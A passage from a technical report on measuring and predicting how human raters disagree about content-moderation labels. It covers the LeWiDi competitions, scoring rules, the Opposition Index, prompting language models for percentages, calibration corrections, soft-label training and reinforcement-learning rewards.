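The model that always predicts 16% ignores the comments. Yet its predictions are within 10 points of the true share on average, and it is perfectly calibrated because 16% of all labels are "violates". Its Brier score is only 0.014 worse than a perfect model's. The model in the last row exaggerates every share and has the worst Brier score, but it would give moderators a perfect list of contested comments.

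A test set of contested comments makes it even easier for a model to score well without distinguishing between comments. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that a model that predicts about 50% for every comment will do well on such a set, because the true splits are also near 50%. The paper adds a ranking score and a calibration score to detect this.

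The Instagram study found a large gap between the two abilities. Calibrating its model trained on splits improved the Brier score from 0.155 to 0.137, but the AUROC for finding contested comments was 0.54 and stayed near chance. The test included only comments that most raters had called bullying, and about three quarters counted as contested, so it had few easy cases. Disagreement among five raters is also a noisy target. A model might be better at finding contested comments among a site's ordinary comments, but its Brier score would not show whether it was.

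Detection scores need a baseline as well. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tested whether models could detect any disagreement among raters about a comment's toxicity. The models' F1 scores were about 0.92, but raters had disagreed on around 85% of the comments, so a program that always predicted disagreement would also score 0.92. The models did better at predicting how much ratings varied. Across three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language, the rank correlation between predicted and observed variance ranged from 0.29 to 0.45.

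### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

The main public test of predicted splits is a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements, or LeWiDi. The first, in 2021, mixed language and image tasks. The 2023 edition was closer to content moderation. It covered hate speech, misogyny, abuse aimed at chatbots and offensive tweets, and used the log score as its main measure (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023, *SemEval-2023 Task 11*).

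One of its datasets shows that a pooled split can hide a consistent difference between groups. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people judged 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate speech and the others did not.

The 2025 edition contained no hate-speech data, according to Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. It had four datasets.

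| What raters judged | Items | Possible answers | Score for splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | Yes or no | Manhattan |
| How sarcastic a reply is | 7,036 | 1 to 6 | Wasserstein |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 500 | −5 to 5 | Wasserstein |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 500 | One or more of three labels | Manhattan |

Teams could enter two tasks. In one, they predicted the split for each item. In the other, they predicted how each named rater had answered, and the organisers measured how often the predictions were wrong, or by how much. Fifteen teams submitted predictions.

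The system described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) was the overall winner of both tasks. It showed a language model examples of a rater's past answers, predicted that rater's next answer, and averaged the predictions for all the raters into a split. On irony, its Manhattan distance was 0.422, an average error of 21 percentage points in the share who saw irony. Predicting the most common split every time gave an error of 26 points. Much of the winner's error may be noise from the small number of raters, because with about five per item, even a perfect forecast would miss by around 17 points on an item that divides people 40–60.

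Predicting individuals' labels was harder. The winning system got 28.9% of individual irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always choosing the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline on irony. The winner also did less well on the two small datasets, where a system called twinhter led or tied for the lead. Those datasets had only 50 test items each, so their rankings are less reliable.

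The competition's three best systems all predicted each rater's answers before combining them into a split, which supports keeping each rater's labels separate. Past answers were also more useful than demographic details. When Sorensen and Choi gave the model only one example per rater, its distance on sarcasm rose from 0.746 to 0.851, but removing demographics raised it only to 0.751. Language models tend to miss disagreement that isn't obvious from the text. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, found that their second-placed system often predicted unanimity where raters had disagreed. In one exchange, someone recalled the days of silver rupees and another person replied, "How old are you?" More than half of the raters found the reply ironic, though it looks like a plain question.

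The organisers replaced the log score with distance measures because earlier research had found that the log score behaved counterintuitively. But with so few raters per item, the new measures can reward predictions that are more extreme than the true shares. Sorensen and Choi noticed that the best split to submit depended on how well calibrated their probabilities were. On two datasets, they got better results in development by blending the predicted probabilities with single-answer predictions. Blending may have corrected predictions that were not extreme enough, or it may have exploited the score. A proper score would help to distinguish these explanations.

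All the raters in the 2025 test data had also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the competition therefore did not test predictions for new people. A site would need such predictions to describe readers who have never labelled anything.

### Measuring opposition in graded ratings

When raters use a scale, the share who object may not show how far apart the raters are. Of the ten bike-lock raters, six chose "not at all" demeaning, three "somewhat" and one "very". If all four objectors had chosen "very", the share would still be 40%, but the raters would be much more polarised.

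Zhang and Çöltekin propose the Opposition Index to measure this. They divide the scale into low, middle and high ratings and calculate

2 × min(*P*low, *P*high) × (1 − *P*mid),

where each *P* is the share of ratings in that part of the scale. The index is 1 if half the raters are at each end and 0 if nobody occupies one of the ends. For the 60–30–10 split it is 2 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.14. For 60–0–40 it is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.80.

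Their models could separate comments with no opposition from those with some, but their predictions were too low for the most polarised comments. The predicted index was typically about 0.4 when the observed index was close to 1. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that such comments were too rare to learn from, that a few careless ratings may have inflated the index, and that some opposition depends on raters' beliefs, which the model has no information about.

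Small panels could produce the same pattern even with a perfect model. Suppose 20% of people would give a comment the highest rating and 80% the lowest, so its true index is 0.4. Four random raters will divide 2–2 about 15% of the time, and the observed index will then be 1. A model that predicts 0.4 is right but will then appear to underestimate the split. The index should therefore be reported with the number of raters, and a site should be wary of judging a model only on comments that look highly polarised.

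### The minimum to report

A site or vendor that publishes predicted splits should report at least these figures:

1. **The Brier score against individual raters whose labels the model has not seen.** Beside it should stand the estimated score of a perfect forecast and the score for always stating the average split.
2. **Calibration against raters' labels.** Among comments for which the model predicts 35% to 45% "violates", for example, what share of the labels were "violates"?
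3. **The AUROC for finding contested comments,** with the definition of "contested" and the share of test comments that met it.
4. **For graded ratings, the Wasserstein distance and the predicted and observed Opposition Index.** The Wasserstein distance needs many raters per comment to be reliable.
5. **The rater population and the number of raters per comment,** with separate scores for every group whose split the site intends to report.

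## How well language models predict disagreement without special training

A site with few labels of its own might use an existing language model to predict how its readers would judge a comment. These models are trained on text by many people, so they may reflect where people differ. The prediction depends heavily on how the site extracts it from the model.

### Three ways to get a split

Suppose a model has learned enough to predict correctly that 40% of readers would object to the bike-lock comment.

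| Method | Question to the model | What the number measures | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | "What percentage of our readers would say this violates the rule?" | The model's estimate of readers' answers | 40% |
| Sampling | "Does this violate the rule?", asked ten times | How much the model's own answer varies | 0%, if it always gives the majority's answer |
| Word probabilities | "Does this violate the rule?", asked once | The chance that the model's answer is "yes" | Near 0%, for the same reason |

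Only the first question is about readers. The other two measure how settled the model's own answer is, and it can be very settled even when people disagree.

Sampling also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 at temperature 1, the share of "yes" answers at temperature *T* is 0.4^(1/*T*) / (0.4^(1/*T*) + 0.6^(1/*T*)). That is 36% at a temperature of 0.7, 21% at 0.3, and zero as the temperature approaches 0. The site could therefore get almost any minority share by changing a setting unrelated to its readers.

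Reading a model's word probabilities directly avoids the random variation that comes from sampling answers. *System1-Arena* (2026) describes the usual procedure as taking the probability of each permitted answer at the start of the reply and adding together variants such as "Yes" and "yes". If the two forms of "yes" total 36%, the two forms of "no" total 54%, and other words take the remaining 10%, the share for "yes" is 36 / (36 + 54) = 40%. If the model reasons before answering, the procedure reads the probabilities after the reasoning. By then the model may have settled on one answer, and the probabilities will reflect little of the argument for the other.

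Some researchers instead measure the probability of a whole sentence, such as "This comment is demeaning". *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) warns that this probability reflects how likely the wording is, not necessarily how likely the statement is to be true.

Stated percentages have a different weakness, because they can change with the format of the request. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for several estimates of probabilities that have a known correct value. Asking for a weight beside each estimate raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. A plain average of the same estimates was about as accurate as the weighted one, so the error rose because the request for weights changed the estimates. These problems had correct answers, so they do not show which format best predicts human splits, but a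 site should choose one format and keep to it.

### The main test

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares asking a model to state percentages with sampling its answers, using five datasets. One contains Gab posts labelled for hate speech. Three contain Reddit comments labelled for positive, negative or ambiguous emotions. In the fifth, raters chose the more helpful of two chatbot answers. The researchers tested 1,000 random items from each dataset and 200 contested ones, on which at least two raters dissented and the minority made up between a third and a half of the raters.

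They used models of five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At each size they tested three versions:

- an ordinary chat model that answered directly
- the same chat model, told to write out its reasoning first
- a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family.

DeepSeek-R1, the largest reasoning model, was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for reaching the single right answer to problems such as maths and coding tasks. The four smaller reasoning models were instead trained to imitate R1's output. Ni and colleagues ran every version with and without five example posts showing how people had split, and with both ways of getting a split. This gave 60 settings (5 × 3 × 2 × 2), though the largest models were too expensive to sample.

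Two measures compared the models with people. The first is the correlation between the predicted and actual variance, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who choose a label. It shows how well a model separates contested items from uncontested ones. The second is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares. A site needs both because a model that predicts 60% for the bike-lock comment, when the actual share is 40%, gets the variance exactly right but the majority wrong.

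The table shows how often the first option in each comparison did better than the second.

| Comparison | Correlation, random items | Gap, random items | Gap, contested items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage against sampling | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| Chat model with written reasoning against without | 64% | 72% | 70% |
| Reasoning model against chat model | 40% | 62% | 18% |
| With example posts against without | 45% | 41% | 37% |

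All of these differences were statistically significant except the 40% and the 45%.

Stated percentages predicted disagreement much better than sampling did, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to sampling. For sampling, the model was prompted to give the label that most people would choose, so a model that could predict the split perfectly would give the same label every time and show no disagreement. Sampling was more accurate at predicting this majority label in most comparisons. A fairer test would prompt the model to answer as one randomly chosen reader.

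Reasoning helped the ordinary chat models. On contested items, however, the reasoning models did worse than chat models that wrote out their reasoning, with an average gap about 1 to 5 percentage points larger, depending on the dataset. On random items, where people mostly agree, the reasoning models' gaps were more often smaller. Making these models reason for longer did not reliably improve their predictions.

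To find out why, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and the matching chat model gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's answer focused on the labelling guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model's answer took people's different backgrounds into account. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on maths and code encourages the reasoning model's approach. This is plausible, but 40 cases from one pair of models cannot establish the cause.

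Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, found a similar problem when they asked models what percentage of a group would call a comment toxic. Turning on a model's reasoning mode could make its estimates worse. They call this "criterion drift" because the model moves from estimating people's answers towards applying its own standard. For the bike-lock comment, a model might conclude that the text breaks no rule because it never mentions refugees, and so predict that hardly anyone would object.

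Example posts usually helped with hate speech on Gab, but they widened the gap in every comparison for the chatbot answers. Larger models were usually better at finding contested items, though size helped less with predicting the shares on those items.

### Small trained models and a simple baseline

Ni and colleagues also trained two much smaller language models to predict how the raters split, using 1,250 to 2,000 labelled items per dataset. The next table compares the better result from these two with the best result from any model that stated a percentage.

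| Dataset | Correlation, prompted | Correlation, trained | Gap on contested items, prompted | Gap on contested items, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.46 | 0.55 | 17 points | 25 points |
| Positive emotion | 0.27 | 0.34 | 18 points | 15 points |
| Negative emotion | 0.44 | 0.53 | 16 points | 15 points |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.18 | 0.29 | 16 points | 14 points |
| Chatbot answers | 0.23 | 0.02 | 18 points | 9 points |

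The small models were better than prompting at finding contested items in four of the five datasets, even though prompting had the advantage of having its best setting chosen from many after the results were known.

On contested items, the prompted models did worse than a program that always answers 50%. The minority share on these items was never below a third, so that program would never miss by more than 17 points. The prompted models missed by 19 to 29 points on average, depending on the dataset and the version, because they predicted far too much agreement or the wrong majority. The small models' nine-point gap on the chatbot answers probably doesn't reflect an ability to predict disagreement. With a correlation of only 0.02, they could not tell which answers divided people, and may have predicted something near the middle for all of them.

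### What a model's estimate is worth

Amin and colleagues found a more favourable result for percentages stated by a model. They used 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 people from the group in question, such as women in the US. One percentage from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' labels. A single person's label can only be 0% or 100%, so it is a very noisy estimate of how a group splits, and a moderately biased model can easily be more accurate.

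Matching five labels is a low standard, however, because five labels leave a standard error of 22 percentage points for a comment that divides people 40–60. An estimate that rough would still help a site with no labels, but the site could not use it to tell readers that "about 40%" would object.

Asking the same model again adds little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Asking different models helps only modestly. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label 1,000 reader comments as toxic or not, and used the share of "toxic" votes to predict how people would split. Measured by squared error, the 32 votes together predicted the split about as well as 1.5 human labels would. On three tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, or which explanation fits, they did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 human labels.

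The result for comments is even weaker than it sounds. Li and colleagues drew equal numbers of comments from five bands of toxicity. If the true shares were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, always answering 50% would be as accurate as an estimate from two human labels. The models' errors were too similar for combining their votes to cancel them out. Each model also had to give a single verdict, so its answer couldn't show that a comment was a close call.

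Votes from several models can still help a site find contested texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 models and three human coders the same instructions for 14 political-science tasks. They measured disagreement among the models as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models giving one of two answers. The measure is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, it averaged 0.075 for texts on which the three people were unanimous and 0.250 for texts that split them. Two dissenters among 13 models would produce a value of about 0.25, so most models usually agreed even on the texts that split people.

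Much of that disagreement came from unclear instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models may be less useful for finding texts that divide people over values.

Repeated answers from one model are a weaker signal of disagreement. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, collected 40 answers per model for each of 2,000 Reddit comments. The correlation between the spread of a model's answers and the spread of people's labels was only 0.20 to 0.24 across the four models tested, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A small model trained on the same kind of labels reached 0.47. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's temperature from 0 to 1 made its answers more varied and moved them slightly closer to people's overall,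 but the correlation stayed at about 0.21 because the added variation didn't track which comments people disagreed on.

### Political videos and arguments about values

Ruiz and colleagues' study of political TikTok posts gives another reason to distrust sampling. They ran each model five times per post, so a predicted share could only move in steps of 20 percentage points. As with Google's Gemma models, the largest of Alibaba's Qwen models was not the best at predicting how people split over whether a post was intolerant. Its squared distance from their splits was 0.20, compared with 0.12 for the medium-sized model. But the largest Qwen model did best on the two questions about entertainment, so size is not consistently a disadvantage. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them more confident, which reduces variation between runs, but they did not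 test this against versions without that training.

Whichever method a site uses, predicting disagreement directly seems better than inferring it from predicted labels. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio et al., 2025) studied arguments on controversial topics, such as the claim that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas. One reader may link this to equal opportunity and another to achievement. The researchers trained some models to predict which values each of four raters would see in an argument, then checked whether the predictions differed. This approach detected disagreement with F1 scores of 0.25 to 0.36, worse than the 0.51 for random guessing. Models trained to predict disagreement itself scored 0.65 to 0.80.

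The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers balanced the training data only for the direct method. It also used trained models, and the best systems in the Learning with Disagreements competition did well by predicting each rater's judgments first. But those systems could average probabilities across raters. A model that predicts only each rater's most likely label can easily give everyone the same label and miss the disagreement.

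### When a model's answer matches nobody's

A model can also choose a label that none of the human raters chose. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, call this a "ghost prediction". They tested four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets graded for hate speech, unacceptable comments, offensiveness or violence. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which compares each new prediction with the model's performance on a set of labelled examples.

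The models were generally more uncertain about texts that people disagreed about, but the strength of the link varied between datasets. The larger models also tended to be more confident than the smaller ones when they made ghost predictions, so a site that sent only low-confidence judgments to a moderator could miss some of these cases.

A ghost prediction can be correct. If 10% of people would choose a label, a group of five raters will often include none of them, while a group of 32 will include none only 3% of the time. This may be why ghost predictions were rarest in the dataset with about 32 raters per text, since the other three datasets had fewer than six.

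Lai and colleagues also examined which people the models resembled. They summarised each model's ghost predictions as a "ghost annotator", a set of three numbers describing how far its answers were from people's. They then compared this with a similar summary for each rater in the offensiveness dataset. If a rater's group made no difference, about 25% of each group would be among the quarter of raters closest to the model. When the researchers built the model's summary from the other three datasets, about 22% of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania were in that quarter.

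These figures barely changed between models or datasets. Lai and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the text from which all the models learned, but the method may also explain it. If the models' three-number summaries are all alike, they will produce almost the same ranking of raters whatever the models do. When the summaries came from the offensiveness dataset itself, the closest group differed from model to model, and one model was closer than average to the young African men. The study is a good reason for a site to check its model against different groups, but it is weak evidence about which groups the model will misjudge.

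### What prompting can and cannot do

None of these studies shows how well the newest models estimate splits in human judgments. Ni and colleagues used open models from around the start of 2025. Nakamura and colleagues included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but asked them for labels instead of percentages. Jhang included GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but did not test whether they could predict human splits. Newer models may do better, but being better at maths and coding doesn't guarantee it.

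Current evidence suggests that a model's stated percentage can help a site find comments that deserve a second look, but only to a limited extent. The best correlation for hate speech was 0.46, which means that the predictions accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how divided the raters were.

A site should not expect a model's percentages to be accurate enough to publish, especially for small or specific groups, such as readers who came to the country as refugees. Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse for groups that rarely appear in their training text, and found that people could still have an advantage in judging how one group's view differs from another's. A percentage also cannot show whether people disagree over values or because some of them lack a fact.

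Before relying on a prompt, the site can test it on its own comments:

1. Take 200 recent comments at random and collect at least five labels for each from the group whose split it wants to predict. Include the full rule and the same context that the model will receive.
2. Ask the model for one percentage per comment, naming the group and quoting the rule. Try it with and without reasoning, and choose between them on half of the comments.
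3. On the other half, compare the model's Brier score with the score for always stating the average share. Test separately whether it ranks contested comments above uncontested ones.
4. Read the comments for which the model predicted less than 10% but at least two of the five raters objected. A few misclicks are likely, but repeated misses on one kind of joke or one target group show where the model is unreliable.
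5. Reword the prompt slightly and run it again. If the bike-lock comment moves from 40% to 15%, the site should not report either figure.

The site should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt. If the model ranks comments well but does not beat the average share on the Brier score, the site can use the model's percentages to order a moderator's queue, but should not present them as its readers' views.

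## Training a model to predict the split

A site can use the labels it has collected both to test a model's predictions and to improve them. The method that takes the least effort corrects the model's probabilities after it produces them, without changing the model. The other methods change the model by training it on splits, training it to state a percentage, or altering how it processes each comment. Correcting the probabilities often provides most of the improvement, so a site should try that first.

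### Correcting a finished model

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number *T*, called the temperature. With two labels, this raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. Suppose a model trained on majority votes gives the bike-lock comment a 10% chance of "violates", or odds of 1 to 9. A temperature of 2 takes the square root, so the odds become 1 to 3 and the prediction becomes 25%. The same temperature turns 1% into about 9%. The site chooses the temperature that gives the best log score on labelled comments the model has not seen. The correction cannot change which comments rank highest or move a prediction across 50%.

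A calibration map uses more numbers and can move probability between particular labels. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* tests one on its Instagram comments. If *p* is the model's list of probabilities for mild, moderate and severe bullying, the corrected list is

*q* = softmax(*W* log *p* + *b*),

where *W* is a 3 × 3 table of weights, *b* is a list of three offsets, and softmax turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1. That makes 12 numbers to fit. The map suits graded labels because people's disagreements follow patterns. When most raters called a comment mild, 96% of the dissenting labels were "moderate". When most called it severe, 27% of the dissenting labels went all the way down to "mild".

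The study compared these corrections with retraining. It kept comments from the same Instagram post together, so no post appeared in both the training and test data.

| Model | Brier score (lower is better) | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels, uncorrected | 0.294 | 0% |
| With a temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| With a map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
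| With a map fitted to raters' splits | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained on raters' splits, with the same kind of map | 0.137 | 70% |
| Estimated noise floor | 0.069 | 100% |

Temperature scaling provided half of the possible improvement without using any information about how raters split. Retraining added only 0.007 to the improvement from the best map. Without a map, the retrained model scored 0.155, which is worse than the old model with a map, and retraining costs more.

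A much cruder correction did nearly as well, scoring 0.154. It returned the average split for comments the model had given the same grade, so it had only three possible outputs. Much of the improvement therefore comes from learning how people usually divide, and rather little from learning how they divide over a particular comment.

The map also works on language models without special training, if they provide word probabilities. It improved the score of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, from 0.342 to 0.149. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.160, slightly worse than the crude correction.

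### Fitting to people instead of votes

A site should fit the correction to individual raters' labels. On the Instagram comments, fitting a temperature to the raters' splits instead of to majority labels improved the score from 0.182 to 0.161. Both corrections use a single number, so the improvement comes entirely from the choice of labels.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* explains why a temperature fitted to majority votes is too low, leaving the model overconfident. On comments that divide people 40–60, majority votes push a model that knows the majority view towards 100% confidence, while individual raters' labels push it towards 60%. For one image classifier, the best temperature was 2.03 for majority votes and 3.18 for people's splits.

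Fitting to votes can even worsen a model's calibration against individual labels. In an artificial example from the same paper, people split 70–30 on one group of items and all agreed on the rest. The temperature fitted to votes was 0.62, which made the model more confident. Its calibration error against the votes fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but its error against individual labels rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

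### Other datasets and other groups

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* repeats the comparison on EPIC, a set of posts that raters labelled as ironic or not, and on ConvAbuse, where raters graded abuse aimed at chatbots on a five-level scale. The table shows what share of the possible improvement each step achieved.

| Dataset | Temperature | Map fitted to splits | Training on splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram bullying | 50% | 67% | 70% |
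| EPIC | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| ConvAbuse | 27% | 22% | 32% |

Temperature scaling helped most on all three datasets, and training on splits added a little each time. The map helped only on the Instagram comments. With two labels, as in EPIC, it has no neighbouring grades to move probability between. With five, it has 30 numbers to fit, so it can more easily fit noise in the data. For this reason, *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) recommends temperature scaling over such maps when labels are scarce. On ConvAbuse, all the steps together achieved only a third of the possible improvement.

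EPIC also records whether each rater was a man or a woman. The two groups called a similar share of posts ironic, but their majority verdicts differed on 26% of posts.

| Model | Brier score against men's splits | Brier score against women's splits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| With a map | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained on splits | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Both groups benefited, mostly from the map. But the gap between them stayed at about 0.04, because a model that makes one prediction per post cannot match both groups when they disagree.

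### What the correction leaves unsolved

The Instagram models were poor at finding contested comments, and correction barely helped. The rank correlation between a model's confidence and the raters' disagreement rose from 0.117 to 0.143. This fits with the success of the crude correction, since a model can improve its score a great deal by being less confident about every comment.

The study also tested whether knowing about disagreement helps a site decide which comments to leave to people. It removed 30% of the comments, as if moderators would handle them, and measured how often the model matched the majority label on the rest. Removing the comments the model was least confident about gave an accuracy of 77.0%. Removing those the five raters had disagreed on most gave 75.0%, and combining the two rankings gave 77.2%, which was not a significant improvement.

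For avoiding wrong verdicts, the model's own confidence was as useful as knowing exactly how the raters had split. But the test counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority, even in a 3–2 vote, so it cannot show whether people should decide such comments. At a budget of 50%, the combined ranking did better than confidence (82.8% against 79.7%). Part of that gain came from removing the comments whose majority labels were least reliable.

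Retraining made little difference to the most serious decisions. After correction, the old and retrained models' grades differed for 19% of comments, but only 2% were rated severe by one model and not the other. On the 487 comments that most raters called severe, the old model was slightly better, though not consistently. A site that mainly wants to catch threats therefore has little reason to retrain.

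### Training on splits

In soft-label training, the model learns from the raters' split instead of the majority label. Training minimizes a loss, here the log score of the predicted split. For the bike-lock comment, the loss is −(0.4 log *q* + 0.6 log(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the predicted share for "violates". It is 0.67 if the model predicts 40% and 1.58 if it predicts 2%. Training on the majority label would use only −log(1 − *q*), which keeps falling until *q* reaches zero.

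The same method works on large language models that grade text. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models on four datasets covering how one sentence relates to another, the quality of news summaries, and which of two chatbot answers people prefer. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the loss above minus its lowest possible value, so a perfect match scores zero.

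| What raters judged | Trained on majority labels | Trained on splits |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Summary quality | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.83 | 0.68 |

These figures are for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy against majority labels changed by less than one percentage point on each dataset, so predicting splits better did not make its verdicts much less accurate. The best results came from giving the splits about 80% of the weight in training and the majority label the other 20%, which made training more stable.

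Chen and colleagues compared their method with untrained models and with models trained on majority labels, but did not correct either kind with a temperature or a map. Some of the advantage in the table may therefore come only from reducing overconfidence, which a site could do more simply with either correction.

Chen and colleagues also replaced each observed split during training with the nearby split that the model predicted worst, because a large model can overfit to the exact split among a few raters. Without this step, the error on summary quality rose from 0.52 to 0.64.

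### Why one label per comment can be enough

A model can learn to predict splits even if each training comment has a label from only one rater. For each example, training adjusts the model's raw score in proportion to the difference between the label and the prediction. Suppose the model predicts a 40% chance of "violates" for comments like the bike-lock one. A "violates" label counts as 1 and pushes the score up by 0.6, while a "does not violate" label counts as 0 and pushes it down by 0.4. If 40% of the labels are "violates", the upward pushes average 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the downward pushes average 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so they cancel and the prediction stays at 40%. At any other prediction, the pushes would move it towards 40%.

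In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove that training on one randomly drawn label at a time has the same expected loss as training on the full split. They tested this on 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. Drawing a new label for each photograph on every pass through the data gave a loss of 0.505, training on full splits gave 0.510, and training on majority labels gave 0.728. With only five or ten votes per photograph, training on one vote at a time did slightly better than training on the split. This difference was consistent across nearly all comparisons, but each comparison used only five runs, and results from photographs of objects such as cats and lorries may not carry over to judgments about sarcastic comments.

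The experiment also shows that the argument can fail when a model trains repeatedly on the same labels. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each drawn label for 50 passes before replacing it, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. A large model can memorise that the bike-lock comment "violates" instead of learning how people split over such jokes. A site with one permanent label per comment therefore needs many different comments and few passes through them.

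A calibration map has too few parameters to memorise its training labels, so fitting it to one label per comment is much safer. On the Instagram comments, the map scored 0.146 whether the researchers fitted it to one label per comment or to all five. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* likewise found that a temperature fitted to one label per item was as good as one fitted to full splits. A site that can afford 2,000 labels should collect one for each of 2,000 comments rather than ten for each of 200.

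### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches overconfidence

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that earned higher rewards. For maths problems, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a developer used this reward for the bike-lock comment, checking each answer against one randomly chosen reader. Answering "violates" would earn 0.4 on average and "does not violate" would earn 0.6. A model that gave the two answers 40% and 60% of the time would earn 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. Always answering "does not violate" would earn more, so training pushes the model to do that, and its answers no longer reflect the four readers who objected. If the model also states how sure it is, that figure doesn't affect the reward, so it can claim 99% without losing any reward.

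In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) fixed the second problem by adding a Brier score to the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*. It earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong. They proved that the model's best strategy is to choose the answer most likely to be right and state the true probability that it is right. They tested this on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%.

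The meaning of the model's confidence depends on what the reward compares its answer with. Suppose 60% of readers would answer "does not violate". The model should learn to output "does not violate, 60%" if the reward compares its answer with that of one random reader, but "does not violate" with nearly 100% confidence if the reward uses the majority vote.

With three or more labels, one answer and one confidence do not give the whole split. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained models to list several answers with a probability for each, using a Brier score for every listed answer. In a test on medical diagnosis, 77% of the listed diagnoses were acceptable, compared with 65% when a model trained to give one answer was run three times. However, the first listed diagnosis was acceptable 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. A site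 that tried this with grades of severity would need to check that its verdicts had not become worse.

### Training a model to state a percentage

A language model can also learn to write the split as a number, such as "0.4", with or without an explanation. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of teaching this. The models read two chatbot answers and stated the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the second.

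The first method trained the model to copy the observed share, using 5,000 pairs of answers with ten labels each. The second used reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one label each, so both methods used 50,000 labels. The reward was 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability the model stated and *y* is the label (1 or 0). A reply with no readable number received a reward of zero.

This reward is one minus the Brier score, so the model's average reward over many readers is highest when it states the true share. The training data doesn't need to include the split.

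The next table gives the average squared difference between the stated probability and the observed share on 1,000 new pairs, each with ten labels.

| Method | Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, no training | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Word probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Copying shares, 5,000 pairs × 10 labels | 0.097 | 0.114 |
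| Reinforcement learning with Brier reward, 50,000 × 1 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Reinforcement learning with log reward, 50,000 × 1 | 0.093 | 0.119 |

Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward worked best for both models. The log reward may have done worse because its heavy penalties for confident mistakes make training unstable. Temperature scaling, which takes little compute, again did well. It beat the model trained to reproduce the split in human judgments in one case and nearly matched it in the other.

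The variety of the data seems to matter more than the number of labels per item. Li and colleagues got worse results from reinforcement learning on the 5,000 pairs with ten labels each than on 50,000 pairs with one label each. The copying method may also be handicapped by treating a percentage as text. If the right answer is "0.4", training does not treat "0.5" as a nearer miss than "0.9", whereas the Brier reward does.

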